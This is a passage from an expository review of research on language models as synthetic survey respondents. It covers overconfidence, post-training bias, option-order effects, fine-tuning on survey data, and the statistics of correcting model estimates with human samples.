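| People who say yes | Gap | Model is too certain | Gap | Model always gives the likeliest answer | Gap |
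|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% and 60% | 20 | 31% and 69% | 38 | 0% and 100% | 100 |
| 80% and 95% | 15 | 94% and 99.7% | 6 | 100% and 100% | 0 |

In the middle columns, each answer's probability is squared, then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 100%. Setting a model's temperature, which controls how random its choices are, to half the normal value has the same effect. The same mistake widens the gap between groups whose majorities disagree and narrows it between groups whose majorities agree.

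GPT-5.2's answers in Verasight's survey match this pattern on the value of a degree, where the majority view in both income bands became unanimous. The pattern doesn't explain the answers on health care. None of the poorer synthetic respondents gave the answer that most poorer people gave, so the model must also have been wrong about which view most of that group held.

Asking a model for the probability of each answer avoids forcing it to choose one, but the model still exaggerates how closely answers follow demographic traits. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, these traits typically explained 8 percentage points more of the variation in Claude Sonnet 4.6's single answers to the American questions than in people's answers. When the model gave probabilities, they explained 10 points more.

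Models could be too certain because of how they learn from text or because of the training that follows. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson blame the learning from text. They argue that it rewards a model for producing the more likely text, and so discourages it from representing a range of views. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because the training favors predicting the correct split as long as the model can tell which kind of text it is reading. The standard penalty for each word is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. If a sentence continues one way 70% of the time and another way 30% of the time, a model that gives the first continuation a probability of 70% has an average penalty of 0.61, and one that gives it 99% has an average penalty of 1.39.

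The researchers have much stronger evidence that models give too narrow a range of answers. They sorted the answers to each question into five categories, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to use only three of them in 100 answers. Raising GPT-4's temperature to 1.4 made its text incoherent, and its answers were still less varied than people's on three of the four measures.

### Post-training

Post-training is a more likely cause of the narrow answers. *SimBench* found that assistant models lost their advantage over models trained only to predict text when people were sufficiently divided. One model in the 2023 experiments also gave less varied answers than people did, even though its makers had removed moralizing answers from its training examples. However, it had still learned from examples of chatbot answers, so its results don't rule out post-training as the cause.

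Post-training may also favor some views over others. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus et al., 2023) compared models' answers with those of 60 groups of Americans. When the prompt didn't include a persona, some of the models came closest to people who were liberal, well educated, well paid and not religious. Describing a group in the prompt brought the answers only slightly closer to that group's. Companies have since replaced all the models in the study.

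In *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation*, Jian, Mou and colleagues (2026) tested one stage of post-training directly. They gave five open-weight models further training on pairs of answers in which a person or another AI had labeled the better one, then compared each model's accuracy for 59 countries before and after. In most cases accuracy did not improve, and the differences between countries stayed about the same or grew. Labels from people generally reduced accuracy less than labels from an AI. All five models had already had other post-training, so the experiment can't measure how much harm the earlier stages had done.

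All of this applies to large groups too. If post-training gives a model a standard set of opinions, its accuracy will fall for any group that doesn't share them.

### Errors that change with the topic

Boelaert, Coavoux, Ollion and colleagues (2025) most directly challenge the training-data explanation in *Machine Bias. How Do Generative Language Models Answer Opinion Polls?* They compared models' answers with the World Values Survey, using the four questions and the demographic cells that *Population Fidelity* later adopted. On each topic, a model gave nearly the same answer for everyone, and that answer was often wrong. For Mixtral on happiness, the typical distance between two cells was 29% of that in the survey.

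A model that gives nearly the same answer for every profile will be most accurate for the group whose answers are closest to its own. Suppose a model says that 60% agree, whatever the profile. If 58% of young people and 75% of old people agree, the model appears to represent the young well. On the next topic, it may appear to represent the old better. Boelaert and colleagues found that the errors varied randomly from topic to topic, a pattern they call "machine bias". An abstract for a seminar on the work, *Les LLM ont-ils leur propre vision du monde ?* (2024), attributes most of the error to the nature of current models and not to their training data alone.

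If thin data about certain groups were the main cause, models should be inaccurate for those groups on topic after topic. The errors instead look random, which is evidence against thin data alone explaining them. That evidence is limited because the groups tested combine standard demographic traits, and none is niche. The amount of text also varies by topic, so the apparent randomness could partly reflect what people happen to write about.

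The finding suggests changing the toy model so that a low w moves the prediction toward the language model's default answer, which may be far from the true population share. With a default of 20%, a weight of 0.2 and accurate evidence that 80% of the group agrees, the prediction is 32% instead of 56%. Some models do have defaults this inaccurate. Before Wang, Shan and Ku added demographic facts, their eleven models' estimates for the whole sample were off by 22 to 51 points, and adding the facts reduced the median model's error by less than a point.

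The order of the answer options can determine a model's default answer. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024) put questions from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey to 43 models. The models tended to choose options in certain positions or with certain labels, such as "A". When the researchers shuffled the options to cancel this out, the answers became almost evenly spread across the options, whatever the model's size or training data.

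A model that has no information about any group and splits its answers to a yes-or-no question evenly will still appear to represent some groups better than others. Its error is 2 percentage points for a group in which 52% say yes and 35 points for one in which 85% do. Anyone who compared the two errors might wrongly conclude that the model's training data had favored the first group.

The order of the options affects newer models less, but it still matters. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, reversing it changed 14% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers to World Values Survey questions and 23% of Claude Haiku 4.5's. Evenly spread answers also seem to be less of a problem now, since many recent models make the opposite mistake and predict the same answer for almost everyone.

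On new or obscure questions, a model has little to rely on except its default. Text written before a recent zoning debate can't contain any group's views on it, so the model's answers are no more reliable for large groups than for small ones. Many people also have no opinion on such questions, but models tend to give them one. On vaccine safety, 26% of the respondents in *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* chose the neutral answer. Earlier research suggests that most people who choose "neither agree nor disagree" have no view on the matter. The models avoided the neutral answer and seem to have inferred a position from each profile. On another question, they overused the middle category, choosing it for between 56% and 86% of respondents, when 38% of people chose it.

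### Whether more text brings more accuracy

Comparisons between countries come closer to testing the training-data explanation, because some countries produce far more text than others. Jian and colleagues tested nine open-weight models on 160 World Values Survey questions. For most of the models, accuracy was higher in countries where more people use the internet, and in countries that are richer, better governed and more individualistic. These traits tend to occur together, so the correlations can't show whether the amount of text affects accuracy.

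The differences between countries were small compared with the overall error. Jian and colleagues scored each model from 0 to 1, where 1 means that its answers match the human distribution exactly. The most accurate model, GLM-4-9B, averaged 0.739, or 0.261 short of a perfect score, with a standard deviation of only 0.036 between countries. Most of the error was therefore common to rich and poor countries, so a lack of text about particular countries can't easily explain it.

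GLM-4-9B's answers for Iraq also don't fit a simple pull toward better-documented countries. More than 95% of Iraqis and about 60% of Americans say they trust their family completely, but the model predicted about 40% for both. Jian and colleagues interpret this as a drift toward American answers, and on more than half of the questions the model's answers for Iraq were closer to America's than to Iraq's. But a drift alone would have given a figure between 60% and 95%, so on this question the model seems to have used a default that was wrong for both countries.

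Further training on text in a country's language raised accuracy slightly. The researchers compared a version of Llama 2 with versions trained further on one of six languages, and average accuracy rose for all six. For Arabic, the average gain was about 1.6%, ranging from a 1.2% loss in Jordan to a 3.4% gain in Morocco. This comparison is the closest thing to an experiment on the training-data explanation, and it suggests a real but small effect. A stronger test would use a newer model and choose the added text for what it reveals about people's opinions.

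Adding the missing information to the prompt had a bigger effect. When the prompt included the same demographic group's answers to three related questions, the relative spread in GLM-4-9B's accuracy between countries fell by almost half, and accuracy rose more for poorer countries than for richer ones. The training-data explanation predicts this result if the model knew less about the poorer countries to begin with.

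In other cases the model had the information but didn't use it. When Qwen2.5-72B was asked in English to answer as Jordanians choosing between freedom and security, it gave freedom a probability of 100%, but 90% of Jordanians in the survey chose security. When the prompt was in Arabic, it gave security 79%. More training data can't explain this 79-point change, because both answers came from the same model. However, Jian and colleagues chose this example because it was striking, and Arabic prompts made the Llama 3 models less accurate.

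The loneliness study by Li and colleagues is a second example. GPT-5.6 Terra could estimate the age gaps in loneliness in France and Italy, but it did not reproduce them when it answered as a person.

### The missing test

No published study appears to have compared each group's share of a model's training text with the model's error for that group. Much of what such a study needs is already public, including the OLMo models and the Dolma training text used in the research on rare facts, so anyone can count how often a group appears in that text.

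However, counting mentions would not be enough, because a search for "dental hygienist" mostly finds text about hygienists, often by patients or employers, rather than text by hygienists themselves. To find what hygienists write, the researchers would have to look for phrases such as "as a dental hygienist, I", or for forums where hygienists write to each other. They would also need a separate count for each subject, because a model may have learned a lot about hygienists' working hours and nothing about their politics.

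The surveys would cost more. With 400 people in a group, chance alone produces an average error of about 2 points on an evenly split question, which is small enough to leave the model's error visible. If the true correlation between the amount of text and the model's error were a moderate 0.4, the study would need about 47 groups to have an 80% chance of detecting it. That is nearly 19,000 interviews, many of them with people who are hard to find.

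The analysis would also have to account for how unusual each group's views are, because a model with no information about any group will still be accurate for groups whose opinions are close to its default answers. It would therefore be useful to compare groups that have similar amounts of text but different opinions, and groups that have similar opinions but different amounts of text.

Even a clear correlation would not show that the amount of text causes the difference in accuracy, since groups that write a lot online differ from other groups in many ways. Researchers could test this by training two copies of a small model, one with all the text about a group and one without it. Each copy would answer the same questions before and after post-training, with the options in random order, and give a probability for each option. If removing the text made the model less accurate for that group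 but not for others, this would show that thin data causes some of the error. If removing it made little difference, the error would have to come from post-training or from how researchers ask the questions.

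## Correcting the model with human data

Real answers from people can correct some of a model's errors. Researchers add these answers to the prompt as examples, use them to fine-tune the model, or leave the model unchanged and adjust its final estimate, a step called *rectification*. These methods are less useful for a niche group if the answers have to come from its own members, because a researcher who could easily interview those members would have little need for a model.

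### Examples in the prompt

Of these methods, adding examples takes the fewest resources. A researcher who wants to know what nurses think of a new tax might show the model how nurses answered five other questions about money, then ask about the tax.

An early study, *Assessing Generalization for Subpopulation Representative Modeling via In-Context Learning* (Simmons and Savinov, 2024), tested whether giving models data from the 2016 and 2020 American National Election Studies helped them predict answers to other questions and answers from other demographic groups. The data improved predictions overall, but sometimes made them worse for one group while improving them for others.

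Later tests found small gains or none. In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) showed four models how a group had answered the five most similar questions in their data. The predictions were less accurate than those from a plain persona prompt in six of eight comparisons. The researchers suspect that the answer format they required was partly responsible. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o five people's answers to a similar question, which reduced its error by 7.5%.

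Examples helped more in the country comparison by Jian and colleagues, where each prompt included the same demographic group's answers to three related questions. But these answers exist only if someone has already surveyed the group on a similar subject.

### Fine-tuning on group results

Suh and colleagues also built a dataset for fine-tuning, called SubPOP. It contains 3,229 questions from Pew surveys and the answers of 22 groups to each of them, or about 70,000 pairs of group and question. They trained four open-weight models to predict what share of a group chose each option. For each pair, the training penalty is

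Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

where pᵢ is the share of the group that chose option i and qᵢ is the model's prediction. This formula, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, punishes excessive certainty. If 60% of a group say yes, the penalty is 0.02 for a prediction of 50% and 0.56 for a prediction of 95%.

Suh and colleagues tested the models on about 500 questions from other Pew surveys and 133 from the General Social Survey, using the Wasserstein distance to measure error. Compared with a plain persona prompt, fine-tuning reduced the average error by 32% to 40% on the Pew questions and by 39% to 42% on the others. (The paper's abstract gives a maximum of 46%, which doesn't match the averages in its main table.)

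Training on the full distribution of answers reduced error much more than training on only the most common answer. On the Pew questions, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters had an error of 0.173 before this training, slightly better than the 0.178 of a uniform guess. Training it on only each group's most common answer reduced the error to 0.163, while training it on the share of each group that chose each answer reduced it to 0.106.

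Fine-tuning also removed much of the error that post-training had added. The assistant version of the same model started with an error of 0.308, far higher than that of a uniform guess, because it put most of the probability on one option. Fine-tuning reduced its error to 0.109. It recovered less fully on the General Social Survey, where its error was 0.148, compared with 0.121 for the version without post-training.

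Training on survey data reduced the error especially for Republicans. In the largest model, Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, their error fell from 0.174 to 0.093, while the error for Democrats fell from 0.118 to 0.079. The gap between the parties shrank by three quarters. This fits the earlier argument that models have plenty of text about Republicans but represent them in a distorted way. A few thousand survey questions seem to be enough to correct most of that distortion.

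### Groups missing from the training data

The 22 groups in SubPOP include no age groups, so Suh and colleagues could test whether training carried over to them. They did the same for 19 other groups, defined by traits such as income, education and religion. The table shows some of their results for the smaller Llama 2 model on the Pew questions. "Best possible" is the distance that sampling error alone would produce, and "gap closed" is how far training moved the model from its original error towards that distance.

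| Group | In training data | Error before | Error after | Best possible | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | Yes | 0.196 | 0.105 | 0.019 | 52% |
| Hindus | Yes | 0.211 | 0.160 | 0.079 | 39% |
| Muslims | Yes | 0.202 | 0.159 | 0.089 | 38% |
| Ages 18 to 29 | No | 0.185 | 0.096 | 0.023 | 55% |
| Buddhists | No | 0.207 | 0.149 | 0.063 | 41% |
| Orthodox Christians | No | 0.221 | 0.180 | 0.083 | 30% |
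| "Other" race | No | 0.180 | 0.144 | 0.050 | 28% |

On average, training closed 47% of the gap for groups in the training data and 43% for groups outside it. This is encouraging, but most of the groups outside it were large and familiar, and only their labels were missing. The training data still included the answers of people under 30, for example, under other groups such as women, Southerners and Democrats.

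The small groups did worse whether or not the training data included them. Noise in the human results explains only part of this. If the squared noise and squared model error add up to roughly the squared total error, the model's own error after training is about 0.14 for Hindus and 0.09 for people under 30.

SubPOP gives every group the same number of training examples, but the examples are less reliable for small groups. Hindus made up 0.9% of one Pew survey. At that share, a survey of 5,000 people would include about 45 Hindus, and their result on an evenly split question would be off by 6 points on average. Fine-tuning on such figures teaches the model some of the sampling error along with the opinions. The researchers suspect a different problem for people in the "other" race category, whose backgrounds may be so varied that results for White, Black, Hispanic and Asian Americans reveal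 little about them.

Some of the improvement probably came from learning how Americans in general answer surveys. The paper doesn't compare its models with a rule that predicts the national result for every group, so the size of this effect is unclear. But the models also learned something about groups. After training, but not before, predictions for one level of education resembled the answers of people with similar education more than those of people with very different education. The training data covered only two of the six levels.

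More data of the same kind would reduce the error slowly. Training on a random quarter of SubPOP produced at least 72% of the improvement gained from the full dataset. The researchers estimate that a dataset 25 times larger would reduce the error of another model, Mistral 7B, from 0.096 to about 0.07.

### New experiments and new kinds of question

Kolluri and colleagues used a dataset of 2.9 million answers from 400,491 American participants in 210 social science experiments. They fine-tuned models, which they named SOCRATES, on 170 of the experiments and tested them on the other 40.

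The better of their two models, based on Qwen 2.5 with 14 billion parameters, had 26% less error on the new experiments after training, down from 0.205 to 0.151. That is lower than GPT-4o's 0.174, but the original model had done slightly worse than a uniform guess, which scored 0.203. Prompting the original model to reason before answering reduced its error to 0.166, and the trained model's error was only about 9% lower than that. The trained model was also less accurate than the original at predicting individuals' answers, because it reproduced the spread of answers instead of favoring the most likely one.

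Much larger gains came from training on part of the same experiment. Training a Llama model on people's answers under some of an experiment's conditions reduced its error on the remaining conditions by 71%. For new questions within the same experiments, the reduction was 49%. The 71% figure therefore applies to researchers who have already asked people the same question under slightly different conditions.

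Fine-tuning reduced the average error for demographic groups by 28.5%, but it reduced the gap between the best- and worst-predicted groups by only 10.6%. If two groups had errors of 20 and 25, these reductions would lower them to about 13.9 and 18.3. Both groups would be predicted more accurately, but the worse-predicted group's error would go from 25% higher than the other's to 32% higher. Some of the remaining gap may be sampling error in the smaller groups, which training can't remove.

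The newest of these models is Chiron. In *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026) built it from a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model and compared it with the original and three leading models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. They gave each model some of a person's answers or writing and had it predict answers they had held back.

| | Chiron | Best of the other models |
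|---|---|---|
| New people, 25 areas of behavior covered in training | 52.2% correct | 42.5% |
| People in 4 areas not covered in training | 39.1% correct | 37.0% |

Chiron's lead shrank from about 10 points to 2 on unfamiliar kinds of question. Imam's European model also lost its advantage on families of surveys it wasn't trained on.

Ye and colleagues also had the models simulate the participants in 15 new experiments. Chiron's error in the distribution of answers was 0.076, compared with 0.125 for the next best model. This is a large improvement, but it was measured across whole samples. The prompts for this task describe the experiment but not the participant, so every simulated person starts from the same description. For training, the researchers generated artificial participants whose answers matched the averages and standard deviations in published papers. Those figures don't show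 how groups differ, so this part of the training can't have taught Chiron about group differences.

### Adding the average error back

Rectification needs a random sample of real people from the population of interest. The model answers for a large number of simulated people and also for each of the real ones:

estimate = average model answer + average of (human answer − model answer)

The corrected estimate adds the model's average answer across the simulated sample to the average difference between human and model answers for the people interviewed. Suppose a model answers yes for 50% of 10,000 simulated nurses. A researcher then interviews 100 nurses, and 44% say yes. When the model answers as those same 100 nurses, it answers yes for 51%. The average difference is 44 − 51 = −7 points, so the corrected estimate is 50 − 7 = 43%.

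The interviews alone would have given 44%. The estimate is 1 point lower because the model predicts yes slightly more often for the 100 nurses than for nurses in general. This suggests the sample happened to include a few too many people inclined to say yes.

A constant error in the model cancels out, however large it is, because it appears in both averages with opposite signs. The remaining question is how much precision the model adds. Let y be a person's answer, m the model's answer for that person, and n the number of people interviewed. If the simulated sample is very large, the variance of the estimate is

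Var(y − m) / n

compared with Var(y)/n for the interviews alone. When the model's answers vary a lot but have little to do with people's real answers, Var(y − m) is larger than Var(y), and the researcher would do better to ignore the model. The solution is to give the model's answers a weight, λ:

estimate = λ × average model answer + average of (human answer − λ × model answer)

With λ = 0, this is just the average of the interviews. For any other weight, the variance is

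[ Var(y) − 2λ Cov(y, m) + λ² Var(m) ] / n

which is smallest when λ = Cov(y, m) / Var(m). Substituting that value gives

(1 − r²) × Var(y) / n

where r is the correlation between the model's answers and people's answers. With the best weight, n interviews are therefore worth n/(1 − r²). The table applies this to 100 interviews, and to the margin of error for a group of 30 on an evenly split question, which is 17.9 points without a model.

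| Correlation between model and human answers | What 100 interviews are worth | 95% margin for 30 people (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 104 | 17.5 |
| 0.4 | 119 | 16.4 |
| 0.6 | 156 | 14.3 |
| 0.8 | 278 | 10.7 |

The first row corresponds to the Columbia digital twins, whose correlation with real people was 0.20. A model with that correlation would let a researcher conduct 100 interviews instead of 104.

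A small sample reduces the gain from combining the model's predictions with human answers, because the researcher has to estimate the best weight for the predictions from the same interviews. If the answers are normally distributed, estimating the weight multiplies the variance by about 1 + 1/(n − 3), where n is the number of people interviewed. With 30 people and a correlation of 0.2 between predictions and answers, this increase cancels nearly all of the gain, and the estimate is only as precise as one from 30.1 interviews without the model.

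The correlation may also be lower within a group than in the whole population. A model can predict many Americans' political answers from their party, but in a study of only Republicans, party doesn't distinguish one person from another, so the model has to rely on the rest of each profile.

### What 100 human answers achieve

In *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2026, first released in October 2025), Krsteski, Russo and colleagues tested rectification on three questions. One asked what people had eaten in the past day, to estimate average calorie intake. The other two, from Pew surveys, asked people to compare their standard of living with their parents' and to rate how well Supreme Court justices keep politics out of their decisions. Four small models generated answers, and the researchers corrected the resulting estimates using real answers from 100 people. The table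 shows the average error across the three questions as a percentage of the true average.

| How the model produced answers | No correction | Correction with full weight (λ = 1) | Correction with the best weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic persona | 55.6% | 11.2% | 4.3% |
| Persona based on the person's earlier answers | 50.8% | 9.3% | 5.4% |
| Fine-tuned on SubPOP | 86.2% | 19.1% | 3.5% |
| Fine-tuned on earlier answers from the same survey | 34.7% | 7.3% | 2.8% |

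An error of 5% here isn't 5 percentage points. For calorie intake, which averaged 1,766 a day, it is 88 calories.

These are large improvements over the models' own answers, but they come mostly from the 100 interviews. The best weights for the models' answers averaged 0.15, 0.3 and 0.05 on the three questions, so the corrected estimates were close to the plain average of the interviews. Krsteski and colleagues also report that, averaged over the questions, the models increased precision by 1% to 7%, depending on the method, which is equivalent to having 101 to 107 interviews instead of 100. The largest gain on any single question was 14%. Giving the models' answers full weight made the estimates less precise, equivalent to having only 57 to 68 interviews.

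According to the paper, 100 responses are enough to bring the error within 5% for subpopulations too, but its figures only partly support this. The researchers applied a single correction, based on the whole sample, to a model fine-tuned on the diet survey.

| Group | Error before correction | Error after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 4.6% | 7.3% |
| Men | 13.9% | 8.7% |
| White | 7.9% | 4.4% |
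| Black | 5.8% | 3.5% |
| Mexican American | 7.8% | 4.8% |
| Income $35,000 to $44,999 | 8.3% | 4.3% |
| Income $100,000 and over | 8.3% | 5.5% |

Estimates improved for six of the seven groups, but three still had errors above 5%, and the estimate for women got worse. All seven groups are large, with 717 to 3,608 members in the survey.

Applying the same correction to everyone can make a group's estimate less accurate, because it removes the model's average error, and the group's error may be different. If a model's estimates are 4 points too high for the population and 10 points too low for a small group, subtracting 4 points everywhere corrects the population estimate but leaves the group's estimate 14 points too low. Someone who checks only the population estimate won't see this. Krsteski and colleagues acknowledge that corrections may follow the majority and leave minorities' answers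 wrong, and they call for methods that account for subgroups.

### Dividing responses between training and correction

Researchers can't use the same people's responses for both fine-tuning and rectification. A fine-tuned model may memorize the answers it was trained on, in which case the difference between human and model answers is zero for those people, even if the model is wrong about everyone else. A researcher with a fixed number of responses therefore has to divide them between the two.

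Krsteski and colleagues tried different ways of dividing 1,000 responses to the diet survey between training and correction. The error was lowest when 20% of the responses went to training. It averaged 1.2% when at most 20% went to training and 3.0% when at least 60% did. More training made the model's answers more useful per corrected response, but the gain in precision never exceeded about 2%. They recommend keeping most responses for correction, and using all of them for training only if the aim is a model that can answer follow-up questions.

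If the researcher has a single question and all 1,000 people can answer it, averaging their answers is more precise than any of these divisions, since 800 responses with a 2% gain are only as precise as 816 without it. Training makes more sense when the responses already exist, for example from an earlier survey, or when the researcher will use the model for many questions.

### Relationships within a group

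Researchers often want to know which kinds of people hold a view as well as how many do. *Beyond the Mean* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a small pilot survey could teach a model to predict both. It used a 2020 survey in which 1,466 South Koreans rated the accuracy of 18 true and 18 false claims about COVID-19. Each person's score was their average rating of the true claims minus their average rating of the false ones. The models learned from the answers of 74 people and predicted those of the other 1,392.

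The researchers measured how strongly the score correlated with each of twelve traits, such as age, education and trust in intuition, separately for the real and simulated people. They then compared the two sets of correlations using a concordance coefficient, which is 1 if the two sets are identical.

When the model rated one claim at a time, adding five pilot participants to the prompt as examples made the distribution of scores slightly more realistic but lowered the concordance from 0.80 to 0.61. The best simulator, a fine-tuned Qwen model with 8 billion parameters and an extra layer for choosing among the ratings, reached a concordance of 0.85. A model trained on the same people without that layer reached only 0.60, although each of these two figures comes from a single training run.

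| Group | People | Concordance (95% interval) | Correlation with individuals' scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1,392 | 0.85 (0.76 to 0.89) | 0.37 |
| Conservatives | 215 | 0.40 (0.00 to 0.65) | 0.17 |
| Independents | 812 | 0.86 (0.74 to 0.91) | 0.29 |
| Liberals | 365 | 0.73 (0.46 to 0.85) | 0.22 |

The model reproduced much less of the relationship between traits and scores among conservatives than in the full sample, a difference Choi and colleagues describe as suggestive. A random pilot of 74 people would include only about 11 conservatives, so the model probably had little data about them to learn from. But noise also lowers concordance in small groups, because the human correlations are less certain. Testing the model on random groups of 215 people from the whole sample would show how large this effect is.

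The last column shows that the correlation is lower within political groups than in the whole population, as expected if the model uses political orientation to tell people apart. If the same correlations held for a survey question, rectification would make 100 interviews as informative as 116 for the whole population, but only as informative as 103 for conservatives.

The study also shows how rectification carries errors in the human sample into the corrected estimates. People gave the false claims an average rating of 2.04 on a scale from 1 to 4. Four ways of prompting a model produced averages of 1.77, 2.01, 2.02 and 2.06, and after correction all four were 2.11 or 2.12. These are probably close to the pilot average, which happened to be too high. The correction greatly improved the worst estimate but made the other three less accurate. For the true claims, it improved three of the four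 estimates.

Correcting a fine-tuned model with its own training data failed, as expected. The version without the extra layer estimated 1.57 for the false claims, and the correction changed the estimate only to 1.58.

### How many members of the group a researcher still needs

Rectification depends most on the group's own members, because it needs a random sample of them to answer the question being studied. To estimate an evenly split opinion to within 10 points, a researcher needs to interview 96 members without a model, or 92 with a model whose answers have a correlation of 0.2 with theirs. If the group makes up 1% of the population, a general survey would have to reach about 9,200 people to include 92 members.

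Researchers can put examples in the prompt without having answers to the new question, but the most useful examples are the group's own answers to related questions. Examples from other people can make the estimate for the group worse, and researchers need some answers from the group to tell whether this has happened.

Of the three methods, only fine-tuning has clearly improved estimates for groups missing from the human data. The improvement was smallest for some of the least familiar groups, and its size for a new group has to be measured by interviewing members of that group. For a single question, this costs as much as a survey, since 100 interviews are enough to give the answer to within about 10 points.

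Checking becomes worthwhile when the same 100 people answer many questions. If a fine-tuned model accurately predicts their answers to 30 questions about working conditions, a researcher has some reason to trust it on the 31st. The results for SOCRATES and Chiron suggest that the researcher shouldn't extend this trust to questions on a different subject.

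## What the gap means for survey and market research

Ordinary surveys are an expensive way to learn about small groups, such as surgeons or patients with a rare disease. According to The Conversation's *AI is replacing humans in responding to some surveys* (2026), one provider charges tens of thousands of dollars for a 10-minute survey of 1,000 people. A general sample of that size would include about ten members of a group that makes up 1% of the population.

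Vendors advertise synthetic samples for small or hard-to-recruit groups. Artificial Societies, which sells simulated audiences, says it "specialises in the audiences traditional research struggles to recruit", including policymakers and niche communities. *Introducing Syntheo* (Sharma, 2025) promotes a rival product for reaching rare-disease patients, executives and rural populations. Another vendor, Fishdog, concedes that there is little case for replacing human panels of ordinary consumers, but argues that synthetic research is most useful where panels are weakest. These are sales claims, and published tests cover very few of these groups.

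In *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research*, a report for the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues (2026) expect synthetic responses to be less accurate for groups that cost more to reach. If they are right, vendors' products work worst for the groups where the products would save the most money.

### How many interviews an estimate is worth

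An estimate's worth in interviews, a measure that some of the earlier tests used, follows from its error. If a share p of the group holds a view and the model is off by b, setting b² equal to the expected squared error of n interviews gives

n = p(1 − p) / b²

With p = 0.5 and an error of 8 points, n is 0.25/0.08², or about 39 people.

| Model's error (points) | Worth in people, if 50% say yes | Worth in people, if 80% say yes |
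|---|---|---|
| 4 | 156 | 100 |
| 8 | 39 | 25 |
| 10 | 25 | 16 |
| 15 | 11 | 7 |
| 30 | 3 | 2 |

These errors span the range in Verasight's first political test, from the topline to the smallest subgroups.

The table assumes that the model misses by the same amount on every question. If 8 points is an average over many questions, it should be compared with the average miss of a random sample, which makes the model as accurate as a sample of at most about 25 people instead of 39. Noise in the human results has the opposite effect. Suppose the root-mean-square gap between a model and a sample of 100 people is 8 points. Sampling error alone would produce a gap of about 5 points, so the model's own error is about √(8² − 5²), or 6.2 points, which makes it as accurate as a sample of 64 people.

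The formula also gives some support to vendors' arguments. If a general survey of 1,000 people included ten members of the group, its estimate for the group would have a typical error of 16 points. A model that was off by 8 points would be far more accurate, and one that was off by 15 would do about as well. But the buyer doesn't know the model's error for that group and can't tell from the estimate whether it is off by 4 points or 30.

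If the researcher did know the model's typical error, she could combine its estimate with the ten interviews. Suppose earlier questions show that the model typically misses by 8 points for this group, equally often in each direction. If she gives the model's estimate a weight of 39 and the interviews a weight of 10, the result is about as accurate as 49 interviews.

Generating more synthetic respondents does not reduce b, as Verasight found when it simulated 5,000 people instead of 500. A sample of 10,000 would have a calculated margin of error of 1 point, but if the model is 8 points off, the estimate is only as accurate as a human survey with a margin of 16 points. Rothschild and colleagues advise researchers not to report the number of AI respondents, because it is a poor measure of data quality.

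### Estimating a model's worth from earlier questions

Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, developed a way to choose how many synthetic answers to use. It requires a set of similar questions that people have already answered:

1. For each of these questions, the model generates a large number of answers.
2. The researcher calculates a confidence interval from the first few answers, then recalculates it as more answers come in. The interval narrows around the model's average.
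3. At each sample size, the researcher counts the questions for which the interval misses the human average.
4. The researcher picks the largest sample size before the misses become too common. For a 95% interval, the limit is 2.5% of questions instead of 5%, because noise in the human average can hide a miss.

The researchers calculated each interval as if it came from half as many answers, so they halved the chosen sample size to estimate how many human respondents each model was equivalent to. On 385 opinion questions from Pew surveys, GPT-4o was equivalent to about 58 people, the most of the eight models tested. When the models predicted how many schoolchildren would answer maths questions correctly, no model was equivalent to more than about 20 people.

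The figure of 58 is generous because the experiments used a cautious formula that produces much wider intervals than pollsters normally report. A wider interval can still contain the true value when the model's average is further off. On a scale from −1 to 1, GPT-4o's interval would extend at least 0.36 either side of its average. An ordinary 95% interval from 58 real people would extend 0.26 at most, and about 0.15 if their answers had a standard deviation of 0.6. The results are therefore more useful for comparing models than for deciding how many interviews a model can replace.

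They also apply to whole populations rather than groups within them, and to models from 2025 or earlier. To use the method on surgeons, a researcher would need surgeons' answers to a set of similar questions.

### Uses from least to most risky

Rothschild and colleagues consider synthetic responses the riskiest of the main uses of AI in survey research, but the risk depends on the purpose. It is low when a researcher can easily spot the model's mistakes and high when the result depends on the model's information about a particular group.

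Testing a questionnaire is the least risky use of a model. A model can work through hundreds of combinations of answers and find a question that no respondent can reach. The researcher can confirm the fault by looking at the questionnaire, so the model's answers don't have to match those of the people being surveyed, such as surgeons. Researchers could evaluate this use by planting faults in a questionnaire and checking whether the model finds them.

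Models are less suited to finding confusing wording, since they tend to know more than the people they simulate. A researcher can instead ask ten members of the group to explain each question in their own words. If a question confuses 20% of the group, it has an 89% chance of confusing at least one of the ten.

Screening ideas is riskier, because a company may never learn that it rejected a good one. The relevant evidence is how closely the model's ranking of earlier products matches the ranking by the same kind of buyers. If the averages follow normal distributions, the correlation of 0.72 in the Colgate-Palmolive study means the model would put two randomly chosen products in the right order about 76% of the time.

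A human check should include some of the rejected ideas as well as the winners. For example, 50 members of the target group could each choose between a winner and a rejected idea. If at least 33 choose the same one, the preference is unlikely to be due to chance.

Estimating a topline with a model requires accurate percentages as well as a good ranking. A strong record on recent questions about the same subject that can't have been in the model's training data would justify using it for this. The model should also be more accurate than reusing the result of the last human survey.

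A sample of 100 people can't verify a single estimate very precisely, because its margin of error is about 10 points. It is more informative if the same people answer many questions:

model's typical error = √( average squared gap − p(1 − p)/n )

If 100 people answer 30 questions, the average squared gap between their results and the model's might be 89. On evenly split questions, sampling error accounts for 25 of that. The remaining 64 is the model's own squared error, and its square root gives a typical error of 8 points. If the questions are unrelated, the 95% range for that typical error is roughly 6 to 10 points. With 30 people, the range would be 0 to about 11 points, too wide to distinguish an excellent model from a poor one.

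Comparing segments is riskier still, since a model can get the overall result right but the differences between segments wrong. To justify this use, a model would have to predict differences between the same segments on other questions more accurately than a rule that assumes no difference.

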